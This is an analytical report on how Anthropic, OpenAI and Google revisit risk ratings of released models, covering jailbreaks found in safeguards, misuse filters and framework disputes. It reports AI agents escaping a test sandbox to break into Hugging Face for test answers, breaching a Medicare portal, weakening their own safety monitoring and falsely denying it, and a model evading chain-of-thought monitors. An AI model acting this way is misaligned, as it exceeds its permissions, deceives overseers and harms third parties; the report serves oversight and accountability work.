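| October 2025 | Pilot sabotage report | Practice for future duties | Very low, not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | New model | Very low, not negligible |
| February 2026 | First Risk Report | New reporting duty | Very low |
| April 2026 | Risk update on Mythos Preview | New model | Very low, but higher than before |
| June 2026 | System card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | New model | Very low |
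| August 2026 | Second Risk Report | Schedule, with field evidence changing the rating | Low |
| September 2026 | System card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | New model | Low |

The risk labels are too broad to reflect every change, as the April assessment shows. thezvi pointed out that "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definitions. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 system card, which had given the risk as "low" while the detailed section gave it as "very low". The official rating became "low" seven weeks later.

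### Looking back at earlier judgments

Anthropic also reviews past decisions in its Risk Reports, and the February 2026 report includes a section on earlier development and deployment decisions. Anthropic conducts these reviews on a schedule, and its policy requires them only for certain internal deployments.

In August, Anthropic corrected its published February rating for chemical and biological weapons because of a gap in its filters on contractor platforms. The internal setting that switched off the filters had also switched off logging, so the usual reviews could not reveal the problem.

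Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised the rating. As with misalignment, it had become less confident in its assessment but had not found that a catastrophe nearly happened.

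The same platforms had a second problem, which Anthropic confirmed after an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had obtained unauthorized access to several models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, though the route had been open for several weeks. It resolved the problem informally and later described the resolution in the August report.

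Outside reviewers can also question a published assessment. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and said that, on the evidence there alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

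Anthropic can also reach a different result by changing the threshold. Until May 2026, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. In August, it said its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. The same evidence could have put them over the old one. thezvi accepts that good evidence can justify looser rules, but wants changes to require much stronger justification when a model may be about to cross a threshold.

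Outsiders also cannot see all the evidence behind the August ratings. One criticism in the review that Anthropic generated with Mythos 5 was that the company had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment. The review recommended publishing a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but kept the redaction. When the report came out, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an external review of it.

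## OpenAI from 2023 to early 2026: new designations for new models

There is no public record of OpenAI reopening a determination about a released model between December 2023, when it issued its first framework, and the end of June 2026. During that time it designated models High for biology and later for cybersecurity, each time as it released the model. It also fixed many flaws in released systems and withdrew one update within days, but it treated these as product or security problems.

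### The early scorecards

OpenAI had planned to update its Scorecard frequently, but it published ratings when it released new products. By April 2025 it had published findings under its framework with GPT-4o, o1 and at least four later releases.

The launch of o1 in December 2024 gave OpenAI an early reason to reassess a model. The company had rated o1 medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. But as thezvi pointed out in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, it had run the framework tests on an earlier version of the model. An OpenAI employee known as Roon replied that the released version was better in every meaningful way. He said that progress was rapid and that the tests were meant to certify that models were not dangerous, not to show off their capabilities.

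Roon's reply makes the problem worse, because a test on a weaker version can clear a stronger one only if the result leaves a wide margin, and he did not point to one. thezvi would have been surprised if o1 was really High, but warned that the same mistakes could lead OpenAI to rate a future High model as Medium. He asked the company which results applied to the final model and had no substantive answer two days later. There is no public sign that the ratings changed.

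### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours.

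OpenAI thought several changes had together caused the problem. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked the update, but later said this was the wrong decision.

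OpenAI mentioned the Preparedness Framework only in passing, in connection with its testing for severe risks, so the rollback resolved the problem informally. That was reasonable, because flattery is far from the mass-casualty harms in the framework. The episode shows that the company can quickly withdraw a model when it has an older version ready. OpenAI also promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking future launches and to add tests for sycophancy.

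### ChatGPT agent and the High designation for biology

In April 2025 the SAG, OpenAI's internal review body, determined that the new models o3 and o4-mini were below High in every category, as OpenAI reported at their launch. In a June statement quoted by the technology site BGR, the company repeated that o3 was below the threshold. That statement is the closest OpenAI came to publicly reassessing a released model in this period, but BGR's account gives no sign of new tests or a new SAG review.

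On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company would treat it as High for biology and chemistry. The designation was precautionary, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company explained that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that a series of gains that each looked minor could carry a model over the threshold.

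This reasoning is sound, but if o3 was on the cusp in April, a modest discovery about how to use it could have put it over the threshold too. The new system belonged to the same family, and most of its advantage seemed to come from searching. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that the new system performed at roughly o3's level on tasks that did not depend on combining many sources. On ten hard questions that required a thorough literature search, it got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually failed, which favored the newer system.

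OpenAI could therefore defend leaving o3's classification unchanged, but it did not publish that argument. It used o3 as a comparison in the biology tests and labeled o4-mini "not a High capability model in biology" in a table, without discussing whether either model's classification was still correct.

In August OpenAI treated the main reasoning model in GPT-5 as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent", and it did the same for later models in the series. Carrying the designation forward avoids a long argument about each new release, but it also gives the company little reason to find out whether ChatGPT agent had reached the threshold.

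### Flaws in ChatGPT agent's safeguards

OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two filters. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model checked whether an answer was safe to show.

Before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched all of them. FAR.AI, a research organization, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours. It warned that the filters relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, and that this monitoring could become a single point of failure. The SAG judged the safeguards sufficient.

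OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two more flaws in the product after its launch, both security vulnerabilities. CAISI combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent through malicious instructions. This worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. They concerned users' security, so they had no direct bearing on the determination on biology.

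The British institute tested the biology safeguards in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on them between May and August 2025. OpenAI responded by changing its products, policy enforcement and classifier training. Some reports concerned configuration flaws that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI had said in July that its protections covered all of ChatGPT agent's traffic, so a flaw of this kind in the released product would have contradicted part of its argument. OpenAI does not specify which flaws it found before the launch and which after.

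These repairs were informal resolutions. OpenAI's account of them does not mention the SAG or a revised Safeguards Report. The company had expected some unknown jailbreaks and considered the risk acceptable because they would be hard to find, people looking for them might lose their accounts, and staff would fix any that became public. By the end of the testing, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger and that attackers would set off many warnings while developing a universal attack. This supports OpenAI's original judgment. But OpenAI published no limit on the number of jailbreaks or on repair time, so outsiders cannot tell how many jailbreaks would have made the risk unacceptable.

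In the system card, OpenAI also promised to revisit the assumptions behind the biological threat model "as conditions change", for example if unexpectedly capable models became public. This is close to a reassessment trigger, but it has no deadline and does not name a decision-maker.

### Cybersecurity: older models as a baseline

OpenAI's models improved quickly at capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, scored 76 percent in November. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) placed the coding model below High but said OpenAI expected other models to cross that threshold soon. In December, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) said the company would plan and evaluate "as though each new model could reach" High.

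The policy covered only upcoming models. The jump from 27 to 76 percent did not by itself show that OpenAI had underrated GPT-5, because the scores came from different models. But OpenAI did not say whether it would extend the same caution to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was already in use.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High for cybersecurity, the first such designation. This too was precautionary. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model to pass the company's warning levels on all three of its main cyber tests. OpenAI ran several older models on some of the same tests, and Irregular tested two of them as well:

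| Test | GPT-5.2 Thinking (below High) | GPT-5.2-Codex (below High) | GPT-5.3-Codex (treated as High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on simulated networks (OpenAI) | 47% | 53% | 80% |
| Flaws in web applications (OpenAI) | No figure in the text | 87% | 90% |
| Network attacks (Irregular) | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws (Irregular) | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection (Irregular) | 53% | 52% | 53% |

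OpenAI's results support a higher rating for GPT-5.3-Codex, particularly the results on simulated networks. However, the 47 percent pass rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking counts four scenarios that OpenAI did not run on that model as failures. GPT-5.2 Thinking passed seven of the 11 scenarios it attempted, or 64 percent, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten of the same 11.

In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking, the older general-purpose model, equaled or beat GPT-5.3-Codex on all three sets. Irregular ran the models with different software, which may explain some of the difference. None of these tests is enough to establish High capability. Still, the results gave OpenAI good reason to explain why the older model remained below the threshold. OpenAI said that the SAG and its leadership had reviewed earlier models and found them below High, but it did not report a new review.

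The older determination about GPT-5.2 also mattered more after February, because OpenAI began to rely on it for a safeguard. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company reroutes high-risk requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which it considers less capable at hacking. If OpenAI had underrated GPT-5.2's hacking ability, this safeguard would be weaker than it appeared.

#### Known jailbreaks at launch

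OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex knowing that attackers could get around one of its main filters. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours testing the filter and found six complete universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. That jailbreak worked on roughly 78 percent of the test requests, with up to 200 attempts per request.

OpenAI decided that the testers' jailbreaks should not block the release and promised to fix them. It relied on several layers of protection, including account monitoring, which is more likely to catch an attacker who needs many attempts. But accepting known jailbreaks at release makes the framework's clause on failing safeguards harder to apply, because another universal jailbreak found a month later would hardly be unexpected.

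Two months later the institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The Decoder reported that OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but that a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. There is no public confirmation that the update worked.

### The dispute over missing safeguards

Days after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated its safety framework and therefore California's SB 53. The group argued that a High cyber rating required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

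OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the SAG, agreed. The company had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in the system card and promised to clarify it in a later version. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the wording was clear.

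The evidence on autonomy was also mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. Elsewhere in the same system card, it wrote that the model's performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI had seen the model produce new results after tens of hours of work. In December, OpenAI's Fouad Matin had told Axios that the ability to work for extended periods was what drove the company's warning about cyber risk. These observations make it harder to conclude confidently that the model lacked the autonomy needed to sabotage research or escape control, though they don't prove that it had that autonomy.

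OpenAI was monitoring its internal use of the model only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. If the Midas Project's reading was right, OpenAI lacked protections that its own framework required.

OpenAI defended its original determination and did not announce a new one. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July 2026, experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards, according to Fortune (2026).

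### Reports on malicious use

OpenAI also publishes regular reports on malicious use of its products, which describe the accounts it has banned. The investigations behind these reports could help determine whether a model has High capability in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale, and staff might find that a criminal group had used a released model to do this.

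OpenAI has not made that connection in its public explanations of its determinations. The system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex base the High designations on tests and expert judgment, and neither cites a misuse report or a banned account as a reason. OpenAI no longer had a persuasion determination to reopen, because it had removed that category from the framework and assigned influence operations to its misuse investigations.

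Misuse does affect safeguards. OpenAI looks for jailbreaks in ordinary traffic and uses what it finds to repair its filters.

### Does the next release do the work of a reassessment?

One explanation for the lack of reassessments is that OpenAI releases new models too quickly for reassessing old ones to be worthwhile. Four weeks after GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI extended the High cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026), and GPT-5.5 followed in April. Staff look at the evidence again with each release, and improvements to shared filters can protect several models at once. A separate review of a model soon to be retired could take experts away from a more dangerous one.

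The explanation works best when the new model replaces the old one, but the old model often stays in use. GPT-5.2 stayed in service as the fallback for risky requests. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August 2026, it kept the July versions of two models in Codex and ChatGPT Work.

OpenAI first designated a model High in cybersecurity 79 days after it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If attackers had shown in early December that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was already High, waiting for the next designation would have left that model with the wrong safeguards for about two months.

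OpenAI could close much of this gap with little extra testing. It already compares new models with several older ones, so it could also report the SAG's current conclusion on each model still in use. A system card would count as a formal reassessment of GPT-5.2 if it confirmed that the model was below High and explained why Irregular's results did not change that.

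## OpenAI in 2026: the Hugging Face breach, the Astra model and the paused training run

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI promised to review the incident under its Preparedness Framework. It has not published the outcome or said whether the breach changed its rating of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that took part. In September it rated a new model, Astra, Critical for cybersecurity, after delaying parts of its development. This was a significant use of the framework, but it was a first assessment rather than a reassessment.

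### The breach and the promised review

While OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, the models got out of their closed test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to the test. The models were running without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on released versions.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were behind it. OpenAI found the connection to its own models on 20 July and announced it the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which it later described as an internal research prototype it had never meant to release.

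OpenAI's first announcement left out many details, and Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) covered the complaints. OpenAI answered that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing a review and that it would publish a technical report. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) said that once it had completed the review, it would take the matter to the committee and the SAG "under our Preparedness Framework". Its public accounts of earlier jailbreaks and misuse had not linked them to the framework as explicitly.

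The technical report came out on 26 August, together with a separate study of the models' behavior by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the breach a "warning shot" and discusses its causes openly. It does not mention the SAG, a conclusion by the board committee or a determination about any of the models involved. No outcome has been made public since. OpenAI may have held the review privately, as its framework allows. On the public record, the response belongs to the second class, because OpenAI cited the framework and published no result.

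The technical report describes how OpenAI handled the early warnings. In late May, a team noticed agents breaking the rules on internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July. It made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet a day later. The leaders handling the July incident did not know how significant the agents' earlier behavior had been.

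OpenAI's clause on failing safeguards doesn't say who decides, and in June whoever was on call had to decide whether to stop the test. OpenAI is now writing rules that tie the severity of a model's behavior to a required response. The rules are meant to specify which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. They are part of its incident response plan, so they could make a pause more likely without leading anyone to reconsider a model's rating.

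### Did the breach reopen the rating of GPT-5.6 Sol?

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

The breach looked a lot like the second. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and the models exploited flaws that its staff did not know about. AI safety experts took the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached Critical, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI said in July that outside tests had shown that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly capable of long cyber operations, and that the incident "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings".

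The details weaken the case against Sol's rating in particular. The research prototype carried out most of the breach. Sol's agents repeated an attack that others had developed, and they copied a limited amount of private data. One of them tried to get wider access and failed. Some agents in the tests also had far more computing time to reason than OpenAI's customers can buy. The breach is therefore better evidence about the prototype than about Sol as people use it.

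However, the agents had shared their discoveries, and OpenAI concluded that this took their abilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". If Sol's rating rested on tests of agents working separately, there was reason to test it again, even if its own part in the breach was small, because the breach had revealed a better way to draw out the model's abilities. OpenAI later gave Astra up to 64 helper agents in its expert-led tests but reported no result for Sol on those tests.

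OpenAI mentioned Sol's rating once during this period, on 7 August, when it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed earlier models, including Sol, "at the High (rather than Critical) threshold". It did not mention any review of the rating since the breach. The statement can't have been the outcome of the promised SAG review, because that was to follow an investigation that OpenAI was still conducting. It restated an old determination, much as OpenAI had done for o3 in June 2025.

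The best evidence for leaving Sol at High appeared on 3 September, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. OpenAI also tested whether the models could break through software like that used in its internal systems. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one. The gaps are large, but OpenAI presented the results as evidence about Astra and drew no conclusion about whether Sol's rating still held after July.

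#### Sol's safeguards

The breach also raised the question of whether the released version of Sol was well enough protected, and on this OpenAI came closer to a reassessment. It tested its production safeguards against what had happened and concluded that they would have prevented the breach. In preliminary experiments, giving a model the instructions and software that customers use cut its tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99 percent.

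This is useful evidence because Sol behaved badly without those protections. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation and placed tempting targets around them, and Sol tried to reach the targets in 56 percent of runs. But OpenAI described its findings as lessons from the incident, and did not say that it had reopened the safeguard determination on Sol and found it sound. It also announced new real-time monitoring for customers' use of Astra-class models, but did not say whether Sol, which had taken part in the breach, would get the same protection.

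The breach is also relevant to the earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. One reason is that a model with High cyber capability and long-range autonomy could get around sandboxes (closed test environments) and monitors. In February, OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Five months later, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and worked for days on an attack nobody had asked for.

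OpenAI has said that its framework requires safeguards for internal use of Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities and "ability to act autonomously". It has not said publicly whether the framework requires them for Sol. OpenAI also did not publish a rating for the research prototype, although it called that model more capable than Sol. It stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July and locked away its weights, so a rating would have changed little afterward. But outsiders would have learned from a rating what protections the framework had required before the tests began.

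### Astra: a first assessment

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from expert opinion and the previous few days' test results that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day. The judgment was precautionary, and OpenAI began to tighten its protections before it had a final answer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI might be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks.

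OpenAI finalized the designation on 1 September, making Astra its first model rated Critical in any category. In the most direct tests, OpenAI's experts set Astra a goal and then supervised without offering ideas. Astra broke through the defenses of a widely used browser in 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it had breached lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to breach the official release. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

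In outside testing, however, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI could have used these results to argue for leaving Astra at High. It chose the stricter reading, at some commercial cost.

Astra's Critical designation doesn't count as a formal reassessment of a model in use. OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to "meets the threshold" while assessing a model it had not yet released, and it had not published an earlier determination that Astra was below Critical.

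When OpenAI explained its slowdown on 18 August, it listed the breach and the Astra decision as two separate developments. This separation is convincing for Astra's rating, because the reasons OpenAI gives for it all come from tests of Astra. But the new safeguards were a response to both. OpenAI said the two developments together had made its work on safeguards more urgent. It had paused some research immediately after the breach, and on 26 August it introduced its new measures as a response "to this incident and, separately," to Astra's capabilities.

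Even for the rating, the separation is less complete than OpenAI's statements in July and August suggested. OpenAI said that Astra was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face. But according to the technical report, a different model from Astra's family gained administrator access to OpenAI's own research systems during a separate test on 19 July, 18 days before OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra. OpenAI points out that the two models had different post-training, which shapes much of a model's behavior. This is a good reason not to assume that Astra would misbehave in the same way, but a weaker one for dismissing the episode as evidence of what models in the family can do. OpenAI did not mention the episode when it announced the Astra finding.

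### Did OpenAI halt development?

Version 2 of the framework called for OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI did not publish the promised update to the framework in time. Whether OpenAI complied depends on what work it stopped, what it let continue and which standards it had published by then.

| Date in 2026 | Stopped or on hold | Continuing or restarted | Safeguards described in public |
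|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra work that did not meet new security controls | Astra work that did | A short list, including isolated test environments, encryption of the model's weights and monitoring |
| 18 August | The largest planned training run and many other Astra tasks | Smaller training runs and tests under stricter controls | Rules on isolation and monitoring, including the 30-minute rule for serious alerts |
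| 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run, for future versions of Astra | Nothing new; OpenAI announced the restart four days later |
| 1 September | Some smaller experimental runs | Preparations for release | The two dangers that safeguards must cover: misuse, and unauthorized action by the model |
| 3 September | No update | Public release of Astra | A summary of the internal Safeguards Report |

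The two-week pause that OpenAI disclosed on 18 August covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra. OpenAI later said that the pause had followed the Hugging Face incident. It was probably not the halt described in the framework. OpenAI gave no exact dates, but if the pause began on 20 July, when OpenAI discovered its part in the breach, it ended around 3 August, before the company had reached any conclusion about Astra.

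In response to the Astra finding itself, OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls. Read strictly, "halt further development" means stopping all training of the model until the standard exists, which OpenAI did not do. On a more generous reading, the clause is meant to prevent development without adequate protection, and stopping only the unprotected work achieves that. Some of the work that continued was also needed to test the safeguards.

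The order of events gives OpenAI another defense. The halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI determined that Astra had done so only on 1 September, the same day it announced that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release. Formally, OpenAI never had a Critical model without safeguards it considered adequate. But any company could avoid the halt this way, by delaying the designation until its safeguards were ready. The process still had a practical effect in this case because OpenAI made an early announcement, then treated Astra as possibly Critical for the 25 days before the determination and accepted delays as a result.

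The published standards are harder to defend. The framework lists the security practices OpenAI will require for High models, but it has no equivalent list for Critical ones. OpenAI instead described its new controls in a series of posts, mostly in general terms. On 26 August it was still saying that the largest run was on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run two days later and explained afterward that new safety and security requirements were in place. Its paper on safety cases, a fuller proposal for deciding when a training run may continue, appeared on 28 September, a month after the restart. Outsiders therefore had no complete written standard for judging the decision to resume.

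The controls were expensive, which is some evidence that OpenAI took them seriously. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work, on top of the delays. OpenAI had slowed down, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted on 19 August that neither it nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic said at the time that its guardrails prevented the sort of misbehavior that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own riskier training.

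### The decision to release Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the Critical designation. According to the system card, the SAG made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The bodies involved, the question they considered and the answer they reached are given here but missing for the Hugging Face review.

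The Safeguards Report considered three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure and a major intrusion into the financial system. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more dangerous requests and added monitors that can stop a task. It also restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. The company accepted that this would hinder some legitimate security work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

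The weakest part of the determination is the monitoring of Astra's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI responds that these results come mainly from tests in which it asked for the behavior, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. In the test with tempting targets, for example, Astra never tried to reach them.

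That answer depends on how well the tests predict behavior in real use. On 9 September OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the test with tempting targets related to Astra's training and to the breach. It also warned that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The correction was sensible, but it qualified part of the evidence for a release made six days earlier. The change log lists no other SAG review. OpenAI also has not published a result that would reopen the determination, such as a confirmed case of Astra evading its monitors without being told to.

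### The agent incidents published by October

OpenAI found more cases when it searched its records. In July it mentioned "a small number" in which models had used other people's exposed login details, and said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

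In the best-known case, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI may have discovered the intrusion only in September, in which case its monitoring missed an attack on a government system for about three months, or it may have known earlier and been slow to warn the government. Either would matter to a safeguard determination that relies on catching unauthorized actions quickly.

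No public record shows that OpenAI tied any of the 19 cases to a determination under its framework, and it appears to have resolved them informally. That is reasonable for a single minor case, but 19 cases together are evidence of how often the models exceed their permissions and how often OpenAI notices. Most of them had already happened when OpenAI restated Sol's rating on 7 August, though it may not have found them all by then.

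Two later cases fit the framework more closely. On 20 October OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one of them had then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). OpenAI thought the cause might be "benign" persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Under OpenAI's framework, a High or Critical model that undermines its safeguards may need a stronger safeguards case. OpenAI has not said whether it revised the case for the models involved. On 22 October METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents.

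## Google: Gemini releases and the alerts they reached

Google has reported alerts for at least five Gemini models since 2025, most of them for hacking skills. An alert means that a model may be close to a critical capability level (CCL), and each time Google concluded that the model was still below that level. It made almost all of these judgments about new models. Google came closest to publicly reassessing a Gemini model already in use when it changed its mind about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which it had first thought might have reached the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

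### The alerts on record

The results for 2025 come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The alert for Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in an archive of AI companies' documents, and the latest two come from Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026).

| Model | Release or model card | Domain | Published evidence | Google's conclusion |
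|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Deep Think | March and August 2025 | Cyber | Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of 12 hard challenges | Alert reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | CBRN | No figures in the 2025 report | Alert reached; CCL not ruled out at first, later judged not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Cyber | 11 of 12 hard challenges; 0 of 13 full attacks | Alert reached, CCL not reached |
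| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Cyber | Stronger than its predecessor | Alert reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Cyber | No figures on the card | Alert reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | CBRN | Some experts got usable information for every stage of two test scenarios | Alert reached, CCL not reached |

Google publishes nearly the same response each time, saying that it will continue to deploy mitigations. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, it added that the model came with updated safeguards.

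### How Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert but not the CCL

Google tests hacking skills with 50 challenges developed with an outside partner. Twelve of them are hard, and each covers a single task that slows attackers down, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. A model gets between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and needs to succeed only once. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, which put it over the alert threshold. On two of the 11 it found a shortcut the designers had not intended, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly and counted both.

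Google then used a newer set of 13 challenges that simulate whole attacks. The model has to scout the target, break in, map the network and break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google concluded that the model was below the CCL, the level at which a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

The two sets measure different things, and it makes sense to treat skill at single tasks as a warning and the ability to combine them as stronger evidence of danger. But a score of zero on complete attacks can hide a lot of progress. A model that gets through four stages out of five scores the same as one that fails at the start, and a human attacker could supply the missing stage. Google called the results preliminary and did not report how far the model got. The complete-attack set also has only 13 challenges, so a model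 able to solve a fifth of such challenges would still fail them all about 5 percent of the time.

The older test has also become less useful as a warning. The Gemini 2.5 models had already reached the alert, so the rise from 6 to 11 solved challenges did not trigger a new one. A Gemini model's first completed full attack would be a natural next warning level, but the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash gives no score on either set.

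### The change of mind about Deep Think

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August 2025. In November, Google DeepMind reported that it initially could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CBRN CCL, but that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". It did not date this analysis or describe the evidence. If the analysis came after the launch, it was a formal reassessment of a released model, because Google stated both the earlier judgment and the outcome. Nothing in Google's account suggests that field evidence prompted the reassessment.

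Google also updated its framework in September 2025, redefining its CCLs. In November, it found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CBRN alert that Deep Think had reached before the update. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on a set of biology lab questions, and its score on a virology test did not change significantly. Google attributed its finding to the updated framework, which it described as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

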